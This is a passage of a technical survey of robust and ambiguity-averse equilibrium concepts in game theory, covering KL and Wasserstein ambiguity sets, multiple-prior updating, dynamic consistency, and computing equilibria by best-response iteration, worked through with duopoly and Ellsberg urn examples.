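The second set can be empty. In the example, even odds have the lowest average divergence from the two candidates, at 0.087, so no distribution qualifies if the radius is 0.05. With a radius of 0.1, the set is the same as a KL ball of radius 0.013 around even odds. The chance of high demand can then fall to 0.420, so the firms plan on a mean of 8.52. The same radius thus leads to much less caution here than in a BDRNE, and comparing the methods at equal radii can be misleading.

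Dellaporta and colleagues prove that the second set always reduces to such a ball for exponential-family models with matching priors, which include many common models. The reduction in the radius depends on how spread out the posterior is. In an earlier paper, *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets*, Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024) calculated the reduction for a normal distribution with a known variance as half the ratio of the posterior variance of the mean to the variance of the outcome. With a weak prior, this is about 0.1 after five observations and 0.01 after fifty. A player who keeps ε fixed will therefore use a larger ball as evidence accumulates, which is strange if the ball is supposed to represent ignorance. It makes more sense if ε is a total allowance for error, since smaller errors in the parameter then leave more of it for errors in the model.

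In tests on the stock-ordering problem, the new sets often gave a better combination of average cost and variance than averaging the worst cases did when each method could use only 25 or 100 simulated draws. With 900 draws, the single-product results were similar, so most of the advantage there seems to come from easier computation rather than a better decision rule. In a test with five products, both new sets did better.

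### Doubt about which candidate is right

A BDRNE player is cautious about errors in each candidate but not about which candidate is correct. The smooth ambiguity rule, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, does the opposite. The player calculates the expected payoff U(θ) under each candidate, trusting the candidate completely, and maximizes

E_θ[φ(U(θ))],

where φ is an increasing, concave function. The concavity gives extra influence to candidates under which the player does badly, just as a concave utility function gives extra influence to bad outcomes.

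Shapiro and colleagues describe a closely related variant of their method in which the player draws a KL ball around the posterior weights instead of around the candidates. The duality formula then contains an average of exp(−U(θ)/λ), so for a fixed λ the player ranks actions as under the smooth rule with φ(U) = −exp(−U/λ). Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to Ambiguity and Model Misspecification in Dynamic Stochastic Environments*, similarly distinguish a predictive distribution that may be wrong from a prior that may be wrong.

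In the two-firm game, a ball of radius 0.1 around the posterior lets the weight on the pessimistic candidate rise from 0.5 to 0.72. The firms then plan on 8.47 and produce 2.82 each. They never plan on less than 7.8, the mean under the pessimistic candidate, however large the radius is. This rule protects them if they have chosen the wrong weights, but not if both candidates are too optimistic.

Ellsberg's urns show the difference more clearly. Suppose someone thinks Urn I contains either 30 or 70 red balls, with equal weight on each, and knows that Urn II contains 50. If they average worst cases with a radius of 0.1 around every candidate, a $100 bet on red is worth $29.90 from Urn I and $28.00 from Urn II. Bets on black have the same values, so this person prefers the urn with the unknown ratio, contrary to most of Ellsberg's respondents. A radius of zero for Urn II would restore the usual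 preference, but the person would then avoid Urn I because they suspect it contains neither 30 nor 70 red balls, not because they don't know which of the two it contains. Under the smooth rule, someone with a strictly concave φ prefers Urn II without any such suspicion.

A player can be cautious about both. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) consider a person who allows for errors in each candidate and ranks one option clearly above another only if it is better under every candidate. This leaves many pairs of options unranked. They rank these pairs by adding an axiom they call caution, which leads the person to value each option under its worst candidate. They measure errors with a penalty, but the same idea applied to the balls would have each firm prepare for the worse of the two worst cases and plan on 6.68. They also consider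 less cautious ways of combining the candidates, including Bayesian ones.

The table compares the rules at a radius of 0.1, with equal weights on the two candidates.

| Rule | Chance of ξ = 12 the firms plan on | Planning mean | Output of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior (BANE) | 0.500 | 9 | 3 |
| Limit on average divergence | 0.420 | 8.52 | 2.84 |
| Ball around the posterior weights | 0.412 | 8.47 | 2.82 |
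| Average of the worst cases (BDRNE) | 0.299 | 7.79 | 2.60 |
| Ball around the predictive distribution | 0.280 | 7.68 | 2.56 |
| Worst of the worst cases | 0.113 | 6.68 | 2.23 |

The choice between the last rule and a BDRNE depends on how much the player trusts the posterior weights. After five years of high demand, the evidence strongly favours 0.7, and firms that average the worst cases raise their planning mean to 8.88. Firms that take the worst of the worst cases still plan on 6.68 as long as they keep 0.3 on their list. But before any data arrive, the weights come entirely from the prior, so a firm that chose its prior arbitrarily has little reason to rely on the average.

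### Penalties instead of balls

A KL ball treats every distribution inside it as equally possible and everything outside it as impossible. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, uses a gradual penalty instead. Under Lanzani's average robust control rule, a person choosing alone maximizes

E_θ[ min_Q { E_Q[u] + (1/κ) · KL(Q‖Q_θ) } ],

where κ measures the person's concern that the candidates are wrong. The minimum allows any distribution, but one far from the candidate carries a large penalty and so matters only if the payoff under it is very bad. Lanzani describes the person as concerned about misspecification but neutral towards ambiguity, because the rule takes a simple average over the candidates. Applying a concave function such as φ to each worst case before averaging would add an aversion to doubt about which candidate is right.

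One of Lanzani's axioms requires the person to be equally worried about misspecification whichever candidate fits best. This justifies using the same κ for every candidate. But Shapiro and colleagues got better results in their tests when the radius varied with the candidate.

With a small κ, the value of an action under each candidate is approximately μ_θ − (κ/2)·σ_θ². The player subtracts a multiple of the variance, whereas a player with a ball subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, so the size of the stakes affects their choices differently. In the two-firm game, a κ of 0.064 leads each firm to produce 2.60, the same as a ball with a radius of 0.1. Suppose the firms compete in two identical markets that always have the same level of demand. With the ball, each firm still produces 2.60 in each market. With the penalty, it produces only 2.34 in each, because the same error in the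 odds now costs it twice as much while the penalty for considering that error has not changed.

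## Private information and whether players plan before or after receiving it

A firm learns its own cost before it acts but does not know how common low costs are among its rivals, and its own cost may be evidence about theirs. It can plan ex ante, by deciding what it would do at each cost before it learns its own, or at the interim stage, once it knows its cost. A Bayesian with one prior takes the same actions either way, but a player who prepares for the worst of several priors may act differently depending on when it plans.

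### Equilibrium with several priors

Kajii and Ui (2005), in *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors*, gave each player in Harsanyi's model a set of priors instead of one. Let t list all the players' types, along with any facts that nobody observes, and let A_j be player j's set of distributions of t. Strategies s_1, …, s_n form an ex ante equilibrium if, for every player j,

s_j maximizes min_{P ∈ A_j} E_P[u_j(s_j(t_j), s_−j(t_−j), t)].

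In an interim equilibrium, each type chooses for itself. For every player j and every type t_j,

x_j = s_j(t_j) maximizes min_{P ∈ A_j(t_j)} E_P[u_j(x_j, s_−j(t_−j), t)],

where A_j(t_j) is the set of beliefs that the player holds after learning t_j. If all the players have the same single prior, both definitions reduce to BNE.

The interim definition needs a rule for updating a set of priors. Full Bayesian updating applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set, while maximum-likelihood updating applies it only to the priors that gave the observed type the highest probability. Kajii and Ui treat the rule as part of the game and assume that everyone knows it. They prove that every finite game has an interim equilibrium under either rule, by treating each type as a separate player and applying Kakutani's theorem.

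They also define a version in which players never randomize, though their rivals may be unsure which of several equally good actions they will take. Suppose the trader in umbrellas and sunglasses could also stock a third product that always earns 1. A trader who can randomize still guarantees an expected 5 by tossing a coin between the first two, but one who cannot would choose the third product, which guarantees only 1.

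### Why one prior gives the same answer at both stages

With a single prior P, a player's expected payoff is

E_P[u_j] = Σ P(t_j) · E_P[u_j | t_j],

where the sum runs over the player's own types. Each term depends on the action of only one type. A plan is therefore best overall exactly when it is best for every type that has a positive probability.

Ex ante, a player with several priors evaluates the whole plan under a single prior, the worst one for that plan. At the interim stage, each type uses its own worst prior, which may differ from those of other types and from the worst prior for the plan.

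Whether players plan before or after receiving private information often makes no difference to the equilibrium. In the earlier game where mean demand is 9 and only firm 2 knows whether its unit cost is 0 or 3, suppose the probability of a low cost is between 0.25 and 0.75. Firm 1 prepares for a probability of 0.75, because a low-cost rival produces more, and chooses an output of 3.25. Firm 2 produces 2.875 if its cost is low and 1.375 if it is high. These outputs form an equilibrium whether the firms plan before or after firm 2 learns its cost, because firm 1 gets no new information and firm 2 doesn't need the probability once it knows its cost.

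### The three-colour urn

A player's choices at the two stages can conflict, as in a bet on Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. The player bets on red or black and wins 1 if the ball drawn is either that colour or yellow. Before betting, the player learns whether the ball is yellow.

Ex ante, a plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, so it guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning. A plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, but there may be no yellow balls, so it guarantees only a 1/3 chance. The player therefore plans to bet on black.

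Now suppose the ball is not yellow. If the urn holds b black balls, the updated probability of black is b/(30 + b), which ranges from 0 to 2/3. The probability of red is 30/(30 + b), which ranges from 1/3 to 1. Black now guarantees 0 and red guarantees 1/3, so the player switches to red. A player who can randomize also abandons the plan, because a coin toss between the colours guarantees 1/2.

Fewer black balls would have meant more yellow ones, so the news removes a hedge, as in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example of a sunk cost.

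Maximum-likelihood updating would avoid the switch here, though it does not prevent every reversal. The news is most likely if the urn has no yellow balls, so the player keeps only that composition, gives black a probability of 2/3 and bets on it.

### How a reversal affects the rival

In an example from Kajii and Ui, player 2 chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that loses 2 in a bad state and earns 1 otherwise. Player 1 only wants to make the same choice as player 2. Suppose both know the bad state has probability 0.1. The risky action is then worth 0.7 on average, and without private information both players take it.

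Player 2 now receives one of two signals. In the bad state, the two signals are equally likely, but nobody knows how the good states are divided between them. After either signal, player 2 has to allow that this signal might occur only in the bad state, so its probability of the bad state ranges from about 0.05 to 1. Player 2 therefore takes the safe action, and player 1 has to take it too, although player 1 still gives the bad state a probability of 0.1. The result is the same for any positive probability of the bad state, even if player 1 is a Bayesian with a single prior.

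The two-firm game has a similar reversal if firm 1 receives a forecast it cannot interpret. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 6 or 12, and the forecast is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. High demand has probability *a* if the forecast is favourable and 1 − *a* if it is unfavourable, but firm 1 knows only that *a* is between 0.3 and 0.7. Ex ante, its best plan is to ignore the forecast, so that it faces mean demand of 9 whatever the value of *a*. Both firms then produce 3 and earn 9 on average.

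But after either forecast, the chance of high demand could be as low as 0.3, so firm 1 plans on a mean of 7.8. It produces 2.2, and firm 2, which sees no forecast, produces 3.4. Their average profits are 7.48 and 11.56, so firm 1 would be better off without the forecast. Maximum-likelihood updating does not help, because each forecast has a probability of 1/2 for every value of a.

In other games, the updating rule determines which equilibria are possible. Kajii and Ui describe a game in which player 2 can take 1 for certain or try to cooperate, which earns 3 if player 1 also cooperates and 0 otherwise. Player 1 always cooperates in a middle state, which has probability 1/2. In two outer states, each with probability 1/4, player 1 cooperates only if it expects player 2 to do so. Player 2 receives one of two signals. Each outer state always produces a different signal, while the middle state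 can produce either one, with unknown probabilities.

With full Bayesian updating, there is an equilibrium in which player 2 always takes the payoff of 1, because after either signal the state could be an outer one in which player 1 does not cooperate. With maximum-likelihood updating, player 2 gives the middle state probability 2/3 after either signal, so cooperating is worth at least 2 and this cautious equilibrium disappears. No single prior supports it either, because the middle state would have probability at least 1/2 after one of the signals.

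### Three requirements that conflict

*On Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Games* (Ellis, 2018) considers three requirements. Dynamic consistency means that a plan that is best for each of a player's types is also best ex ante. Consequentialism means that a player who has learned its type ignores what would have happened under another type. The third is that players have the same beliefs and attitude to ambiguity before learning their types, which extends Harsanyi's common prior to players with several priors.

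Ellis proves that if all three requirements hold and every combination of types is possible, the players act as if they had a single distribution of types. A theory of ambiguity about types therefore has to drop at least one requirement, and dropping any one is enough to allow such ambiguity. Even when all three hold, the players can still face ambiguity about an outside risk such as demand.

Kajii and Ui give up dynamic consistency, which matters if players also make decisions before they learn their types. Ellis points out that a player may sign a contract that covers every contingency and still want to renegotiate it after learning their type. In Ellsberg-style experiments that Ellis cites, more subjects satisfied consequentialism than dynamic consistency when the two conflicted, which gives some support to Kajii and Ui's approach.

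### Closing the set of priors under updating

A player can avoid reversals by starting with a rectangular set of priors. Roughly, as Aryal and Stauber (2014) explain, a set is rectangular if combining any of its probabilities for the possible pieces of news with any of its beliefs after each piece always gives a prior that is also in the set.

In the urn, yellow has a probability between 0 and 2/3, and after "not yellow", red has a probability between 1/3 and 1. If these are combined freely, red can have any probability from 1/9 to 1, as if the urn held anywhere from 10 to 90 red balls. Planning to bet on black then guarantees 0, while planning to bet on red guarantees 1/3. The player plans to bet on red and does so, but this consistency comes from disregarding the one thing the player knew for certain, that there are 30 red balls. In the same way, a rectangular set would make firm 1 disregard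 the even odds of high demand and plan on 7.8 before it saw the forecast.

Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the player will learn, so players who learn different things may need different sets. In *Dynamic Consistency in Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors* (Pahlke, 2018), the players start with the same imprecise information, and each builds its own rectangular set using what it knows about the game. Ellis's theorem does not apply because the sets differ. Pahlke proves that sequential equilibria, in which strategies are optimal at every stage of a game, exist with these sets.

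Pahlke takes an example from Aryal and Stauber with one likely state, which has a probability of at least 0.9, and two unlikely ones. In the likely state, the first action earns 101 and the second earns 100. In one unlikely state, the first earns 0 and the second earns 101. In the other unlikely state, both actions lose 1. Before choosing, the player will learn whether this last state has occurred.

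Before the player receives any information, the worst distribution puts a probability of 0.1 on the state where both actions lose 1, so the player plans to take the first action. If the player learns that this state has not occurred, the remaining unlikely state can have a probability of 0.1. The first action then guarantees an expected payoff of only 90.9, while the second guarantees 100. A player who can randomize takes the second action almost always. With a rectangular set, the likely state's probability can fall to 0.81, and the player plans this choice from the start. This set distorts the original information much less than the one in the urn example does.

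### Updating in a way that respects the plan

A player can instead keep the original priors and change how it updates them. Pahlke describes rules, proposed by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff in 2007, that apply Bayes' rule only to some of the priors, depending on the player's plan. In the urn example, a player who planned to bet on black could discard every composition with fewer than 30 black balls. After "not yellow", black would then guarantee 1/2, and neither red nor a coin toss would guarantee more. Firm 1 could likewise discard the values of a that would make it cautious after each forecast, and produce 3 as planned.

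The drawback is that beliefs depend on payoffs that are no longer possible. If yellow had paid nothing, the best plan would have been to bet on red, and the player would have kept to that plan after the same news. Two people with the same information and the same available bets could therefore choose differently because of a prize that neither can still win. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would call this a sunk cost. The defence is that following the plan preserves its ex ante guarantee of a 2/3 chance of winning, whereas planning to switch to red guarantees only 1/3.

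*Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji, 2020) develops this approach for players who apply the smooth ambiguity rule, with its concave function φ, to candidate distributions of types. Strategies are sequentially optimal if each is best ex ante and remains best at every later decision under some beliefs at that point.

This definition does not specify how players update. But Hanany and colleagues prove that the result is the same as if they all used the smooth rule, which multiplies each candidate's Bayesian weight by

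φ′(expected payoff before the news) / φ′(expected payoff after the news).

Both payoffs come from the player's own plan under that candidate. Because φ is concave, a candidate loses weight if the news lowers the plan's expected payoff under it.

Suppose a player thinks that the urn holds either 0 or 60 black balls, gives each candidate a weight of 1/2, and has φ(U) = −exp(−1.65·U). After the player learns that the ball is not yellow, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 0.25 and 0.75, and with these weights the player would prefer red to black. Under the plan to bet on black, the chance of winning was 2/3 for both candidates before the player learned this. Afterward it is 0 for the first and still 2/3 for the second. Since φ is about three times as steep at 0 as at 2/3, the smooth rule divides the first candidate's weight by about three before rescaling. The weights become 0.1 and 0.9, and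 the player keeps betting on black.

Hanany and colleagues add a condition on beliefs after unexpected moves to obtain a sequential equilibrium with ambiguity. They prove that such an equilibrium exists in every finite multistage game in which players remember what they have seen and done. The extra conditions matter most in games where players respond to one another's moves. Ellis notes that solving the game ex ante is enough if the players move only once, just after learning their types.

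Players can also create ambiguity on purpose. In an example from Hanany and colleagues, a large country wants two small ones to make peace. Peace gives one of them 5 and the other 4. If talks fail, the large country can either stay neutral, giving each 6, or punish one, giving that country 0 and the other 10. Small countries that share a belief and don't mind ambiguity never both agree to peace, because their expected payoffs add up to at least 10 if talks fail but only 9 under peace.

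The large country can instead let a secret event of unknown probability determine which small country it favours or punishes. Each small country gives extra weight to the case that is worse for it, and both agree if they are averse enough to ambiguity. This works in an ex ante equilibrium even if the large country would prefer to stay neutral once talks had failed, but sequential optimality rules out such empty threats.

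### Risk-revising players

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (Liu, 2026) addresses the same conflict for players who know the distribution of types but judge their losses by a coherent risk measure such as CVaR, and so act as if preparing for a worst-case distribution. After learning its type, a risk-revising player changes its risk measure to stay consistent with the one it started with.

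Suppose a firm is equally likely to have high or low costs, always earns less with high costs, and judges a plan by its average profit in the worst two thirds of cases. These cases include all the high-cost ones and the worst third of the low-cost ones. If the firm learns that its costs are high, it therefore maximizes its plain average profit. If it learns that its costs are low, it maximizes its average profit in the worst third of cases. A firm that did not revise its measure after learning its costs would use the worst two thirds of cases whether its costs were high or low.

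In a risk-revised Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player minimizes its revised risk, given the others' strategies. Liu proves that such an equilibrium exists for any permitted revision. If the players base their revisions on the equilibrium strategies, the equilibrium is also an ex ante equilibrium.

The converse requires two further conditions. First, if a type prefers strategies A to strategies B under the measure based on B, it must also prefer A under the measure based on A. Second, every type must have some weight in the ex ante worst case. If the firm looked only at its worst half of cases, and these were all high-cost, the ex ante plan could leave the low-cost type with a poor choice, as long as that type still earned more than the high-cost type. The plain average and the worst possible outcome avoid this conflict without any revision, and Liu notes that they are the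 only measures of this kind that do.

An observer may mistake these forms of caution for disagreement. Hanany and colleagues show that near an equilibrium, ambiguity-averse players with a shared belief generally act like Bayesians with different beliefs. Liu obtains a similar result for risk-averse players with a common prior. But a common set of priors limits how much players can disagree. Kajii and Ui extend Aumann's theorem to show that if such players update every prior, and the range of probabilities each assigns to an event is common knowledge, the ranges must overlap.

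### Which attitudes guarantee an equilibrium

All these existence results assume that players are averse to ambiguity or indifferent to it. Azrieli and Teper (2011), in *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium existence in games with incomplete information*, prove that no weaker assumption guarantees an equilibrium in every game. In their model, a plan yields a list of payoffs, one for each state, and each player may rank these lists by any continuous rule that favours higher payoffs. Every finite game has an ex ante equilibrium if and only if all players are uncertainty averse, meaning that a mixture of two lists is always at least as good as the worse of the two. A similar result holds at the interim stage.

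To prove the "only if" part, Azrieli and Teper show how to construct a game that has no equilibrium for any given player who violates the condition. They also give an example with two optimists, who value each choice by its payoff in the better of two states. Player 1 chooses top or bottom, and player 2 chooses left or right. In state 1, player 1 earns a payoff of 1 if the players choose top and left, and player 2 earns 1 if they choose bottom and left. In state 2, player 1 earns 1 if they choose bottom and right, and player 2 earns 1 if they choose top and right. All other payoffs are 0.

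If the rival tosses a coin, either action is worth 1/2 to an optimist, but tossing a coin too is worth only 1/4. Optimists therefore never randomize. If neither randomizes, one of them always wants to switch, so they have no equilibrium. Players who prepare for the worse state have an equilibrium in which both toss coins.

Optimists can still have an equilibrium in a particular game. For example, if two firms both plan on the highest possible demand, each produces 4 and neither wants to change. An analyst can use the theorem to choose a general theory. Suppose that adding a constant to every payoff must add the same constant to a plan's value, and that multiplying every payoff by a positive number must multiply the value by that number. Azrieli and Teper show that maxmin expected utility, which includes ordinary expected utility as a special case, is then the only kind of rule that guarantees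 an equilibrium in every game.

### Breaking ties by the best outcome

If players know which types are possible but have no probabilities for them, choosing by the worst case can allow too many equilibria. Nehama (2016), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model*, gives the example of two people trying to meet at one of four places on a street. Each cares most about meeting, and second about meeting close to home, but neither knows which of the four places is the other's home.

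Suppose the first person goes to one end of the street or the other, depending on where they live. Wherever the second person goes, the two might not meet, so every choice has the same worst outcome. The worst-case rule even allows the second person to go to the middle, where they certainly won't meet. By Nehama's formula, more than 96 per cent of pairs of non-randomized strategies are equilibria.

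Under MINthenMAX, a player chooses the action whose worst outcome is best and breaks ties by comparing the best outcomes. The second person now goes to whichever end is closer to home. If both people follow this strategy, they are in equilibrium, although they meet only if they choose the same end.

Nehama derives the MINthenMAX rule from three requirements. An action that is at least as good in every case should rank at least as high, renaming the cases should not change the ranking, and neither should splitting a case into two with identical outcomes. Any rule that meets all three depends only on the best and worst outcomes. Among those that keep every strict preference of the worst-case rule, MINthenMAX leaves the fewest ties. Breaking ties by the second-worst outcome would violate the third requirement. Someone choosing a concert to attend with a friend could then change their choice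 merely by considering which soccer team the friend might support.

The worst-case rule always has an equilibrium if players can randomize, but MINthenMAX may not. In one of Nehama's games, the only worst-case equilibrium requires a player to randomize between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one whose worst expected payoff is also 0. Under MINthenMAX, the player would always take the risky action because its best outcome is better. The rival's response would then make the risky action lose 1.

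Nehama also applies the rule to a buyer and a seller who each announce a price and trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Suppose the item is worth between 20 and 40 to the buyer and between 10 and 30 to the seller. In one equilibrium, the buyer announces 35 if the item is worth more than 35 to them and 15 otherwise. The seller announces 15 if the item is worth 15 or less to them and 35 otherwise. Every type takes part, but many worthwhile trades do not happen. For example, a buyer who values the item at 30 announces 15 and a seller who values it at 20 announces 35, so they do not trade.

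## How the equilibria are computed and what that costs

Computing an equilibrium among robust players means solving one problem inside another. To evaluate a single action, a player has to find the worst distribution in its ambiguity set, which usually contains infinitely many. Every player's action must also be a best response to the others, so a computer has to repeat that search whenever a rival's action changes. This work is easy to miss in the two-firm game because each firm's worst case reduces to a planning mean, but most games have no such shortcut.

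### The worst case in a KL ball

The duality formula for KL balls follows from a short derivation that also reveals the worst distribution. Let P be the nominal distribution, ε the radius, and u(ξ) a player's payoff when all actions are fixed. For any λ above zero, define a new distribution Q* with probabilities

q*(ξ) = p(ξ) · exp(−u(ξ)/λ) / Z, where Z = E_P[exp(−u/λ)].

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Compared with P, this distribution tilts probability towards outcomes with low payoffs, and a smaller λ tilts it further. Taking logarithms and rearranging shows that every distribution Q satisfies

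E_Q[u] + λ·KL(Q‖P) = λ·KL(Q‖Q*) − λ·ln Z.

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least −λ·ln Z. If Q lies in the ball, KL(Q‖P) is at most ε, and therefore

E_Q[u] ≥ −λε − λ·ln E_P[exp(−u/λ)].

Each λ gives a lower bound on the expected payoff throughout the ball. The bound is exact if the tilted distribution lies on the edge of the ball, because the expected payoff under Q* then equals the bound. The worst-case expectation is therefore the highest of these bounds, which is the formula Liu and colleagues use. If the ball is so large that no tilt reaches its edge, the bound approaches the lowest possible payoff as λ shrinks to zero.

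In the two-firm game with even odds and a radius of 0.131, each firm produces 2.5 and earns 2.5 if demand is low and 17.5 if it is high. A λ of 13.65 makes low demand three times as likely as high demand, which puts the tilted distribution on the edge of the ball. The formula then gives 6.25, which is the expected profit under that distribution (0.75 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 17.5). Other values of λ give lower bounds on the worst-case expected profit, such as 6.11 for a λ of 10 and 6.01 for a λ of 20.

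If a firm doubles its output, the gap between its high-demand and low-demand profits doubles, and so does the best λ. The tilted odds do not change, so the firm plans on a mean of 7.5 however much it produces. When payoffs are not linear in the risk, the worst distribution can vary with the action.

The formula saves work because a player can choose its action and λ together, without finding the worst distribution for each action it considers. If the payoff is concave in the action, the combined problem is concave too, so a standard solver will not stop at a solution that is only locally best.

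### Wasserstein balls and fixed moments

A Wasserstein ball needs a different formula because its distributions can include new outcomes. Wang, Pantazis and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Heterogeneous Data*, give it for costs. For payoffs and K past observations ξ_1, …, ξ_K, the worst-case expectation is

max_{λ≥0} { −λε + (1/K) · Σ_k min_ξ [ u(ξ) + λ·|ξ − ξ_k| ] }.

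Here λ is the penalty for moving an observation by one unit. The formula moves each observation to the outcome where the payoff plus the total penalty is lowest.

For a firm that produces q, a one-unit fall in demand lowers profit by q. If λ is at least q, moving the observations cannot lower the total, so they stay where they are. The best choice is λ = q, and the formula then gives the average profit minus q·ε, as if mean demand had fallen by ε. A radius of 1.5 therefore lowers the planning mean from 9 to 7.5, as before.

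This formula contains a separate minimization for every observation. Each is easy if the payoff is convex in ξ, but even one can be difficult if the payoff rises and falls several times.

If an ambiguity set fixes only the mean m, the dual problem is to find the straight line that is highest at m without rising above the payoff at any possible outcome. The line's average under any distribution with mean m equals its height at m, so the average payoff can't be lower than that height. With the price floor and outputs of 3 and 3, profit is zero up to a demand of 6 and then rises by 3 per unit. The best line gives a profit of 0 at a demand of 6 and 9 at a demand of 9, which confirms that the worst distribution puts all the probability on the mean demand.

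Fixing the variance as well replaces the line with a parabola. With finitely many outcomes, the problem is a linear program. With a continuous range, it often becomes a semidefinite program, which computers can also solve reliably but more slowly. The 2018 paper by Liu, Xu and colleagues, which used sets based on moments, instead alternated between solving for the player's decision and solving for the worst distribution.

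### Solving for one player at a time

For a BDRNE, Liu and colleagues combine the KL formula with random sampling and repeated best responses:

1. For each player, draw N parameters θ_1, …, θ_N from that player's posterior.
2. For each θ_i, draw M outcomes ξ_i1, …, ξ_iM from the distribution Q_θi.
3. Choose starting actions for all players.
4. Hold the rivals' actions fixed and find the first player's best action.
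5. Do the same for each of the other players in turn, always using the latest actions.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the actions change by less than a chosen tolerance.

In steps 4 and 5, player j chooses its action x_j and the numbers λ_1, …, λ_N to maximize

(1/N) · Σ_i { −λ_i·ε_j − λ_i · ln[ (1/M) · Σ_k exp(−u_j(x_j, x_−j, ξ_ik)/λ_i) ] }.

Each sampled parameter has its own λ because it has its own ball. Updating the players in turn is called a Gauss-Seidel method, after a technique for solving linear equations.

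The two-firm game is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose both firms plan on a mean of 7.5 and start with outputs of zero. Firm 1's best response is 7.5/2 = 3.75. Firm 2 responds with (7.5 − 3.75)/2 = 1.875. Firm 1 then moves to 2.81 and firm 2 to 2.34, and the next round gives 2.58 and 2.46. Each new output is half as far from the equilibrium of 2.5 as the one before, on the opposite side. After six rounds, both firms are within about 0.001 of the equilibrium.

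### When repeated best responses converge

The firms' outputs converge because each firm responds to a change in its rival's output with a change only half as large. Tao and Xu state a general condition of this kind for games in which players minimize losses and have private types. Let M_i be a lower bound on how fast player i's marginal loss rises with its own action, and let K_ij be an upper bound on how much that marginal loss changes when player j's action changes by one unit. Let Γ be the matrix with entries Γ_ij = K_ij/M_i and zeros on its diagonal. The condition is that the spectral radius of Γ, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below one. This holds if each row of Γ sums to less than one, which means that each player's own action affects its marginal loss more than all its rivals' actions combined.

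Tao and Xu prove that if each rival j changes its strategy by at most d_j, player i's best response changes by at most Σ_j Γ_ij·d_j. Suppose a game has two equilibria, and let d be the list of distances between each player's strategies in them. Then d ≤ Γd, and applying this inequality repeatedly gives d ≤ Γ^k·d for every k. If the spectral radius of Γ is below one, Γ^k shrinks to zero as k grows, so d must be zero and the two equilibria are the same.

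Tao and Xu use the condition to prove uniqueness, but it also implies that repeated best responses approach the equilibrium. They cite Lei and colleagues (2020), who use a similar condition to prove convergence when players compute their responses inexactly. Such errors are unavoidable with random sampling. If every row sums to at most L and each computed response is off by at most e, the process ends within e/(1 − L) of the equilibrium. In the two-firm game, L is 1/2, so the final error is at most 2e.

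Adding a third firm with the same planning mean makes each row sum to one. If all three firms start at zero and respond simultaneously, each produces 3.75. The price would then be so low that each responds by producing nothing, and they alternate between 3.75 and zero forever. If the firms instead respond in turn, as in the Gauss-Seidel method, they reach the equilibrium output of 1.875 each, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

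Stronger effects between players can produce several equilibria. Suppose a unit of the rival's output lowers a firm's price three times as much as a unit of its own in a market with two firms. The output pairs (1.5, 1.5), (3.75, 0) and (0, 3.75) are then all equilibria. If both outputs start at zero, the method gives 3.75 to whichever firm the analyst updates first. An analyst who ran it once would see it settle immediately and could easily miss the other two equilibria.

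Convexity of the players' problems does not guarantee that every limit point of Liu and colleagues' method is an approximate equilibrium, although they say it does. Suppose two players each choose a number between −1 and 1. Player 1 loses the square of the difference between the numbers, so it wants to match player 2. Player 2 loses the square of their sum, so it wants to choose the opposite of player 1's number. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. But if player 2 starts at 1, player 1 moves to 1, player 2 to −1, player 1 to −1 and player 2 back to 1. Each player's problem is strictly convex, yet the method cycles between points that are not equilibria. If the actions converge and payoffs are continuous, the limit is an equilibrium of the sampled game.

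Caution can make the contraction condition harder to satisfy. Tao and Xu apply it to firms that set prices and privately know their own costs. If a one-unit price rise reduces firm i's own sales by b_i, and a one-unit rise in firm j's price increases them by d_ij, then Γ_ij = d_ij/(2b_i) for firms that care only about averages. They also consider firms that judge losses by the entropic risk measure, (1/γ)·ln E[exp(γ·loss)], which equals a worst-case expected loss with a KL penalty. This multiplies each ratio by

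1 + γ · G_i · (highest price − lowest cost),

where G_i is the largest possible size of the firm's marginal loss. In their numerical test, the ratio is 1/3 without caution and about 0.84 at the γ of 0.1 that they use. It would exceed one if γ were above about 0.13.

These ratios are upper bounds, so a ratio above one does not prove that convergence will fail. In the two-firm quantity game, a KL ball leaves each firm's response to its rival unchanged at one half, while a KL penalty makes it smaller. Under the penalty, a firm assumes worse odds as its output rises, so it expands less when its rival cuts back.

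### Variational inequalities

The players in the matching game cycle because each goes all the way to its best response. Methods based on variational inequalities can take smaller steps. Let F(x) list each player's marginal cost with respect to its own action. The problem is to find allowed actions x* such that

F(x*) · (y − x*) ≥ 0 for all allowed actions y.

If each player's cost is convex in its own action, this means that no player can reduce its cost by changing only its own action, so x* is an equilibrium. In the two-firm game with a planning mean of 7.5, F is the pair (2·q1 + q2 − 7.5, q1 + 2·q2 − 7.5), which equals zero when each firm produces 2.5.

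A standard condition is strong monotonicity, which requires that some positive μ satisfy

(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≥ μ·‖x − y‖² for all allowed x and y.

There is then at most one equilibrium, and small steps that reduce each player's cost lead to it if F also changes smoothly enough. The Cournot game satisfies the condition with μ = 1 for any number of firms, including three, where the contraction condition fails. The matching game satisfies it with μ = 2. If both players simultaneously move halfway to their best responses, their distance from the equilibrium falls by 29 per cent each round.

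Liu and colleagues suggest a related approach for computing a BDRNE when linear inequalities describe the allowed actions. The first-order conditions of all the players' problems could be solved together as a nonlinear complementarity problem. At a solution, each action either has a marginal payoff of zero or is at a limit that stops the player from gaining by changing it further.

### Players with different data

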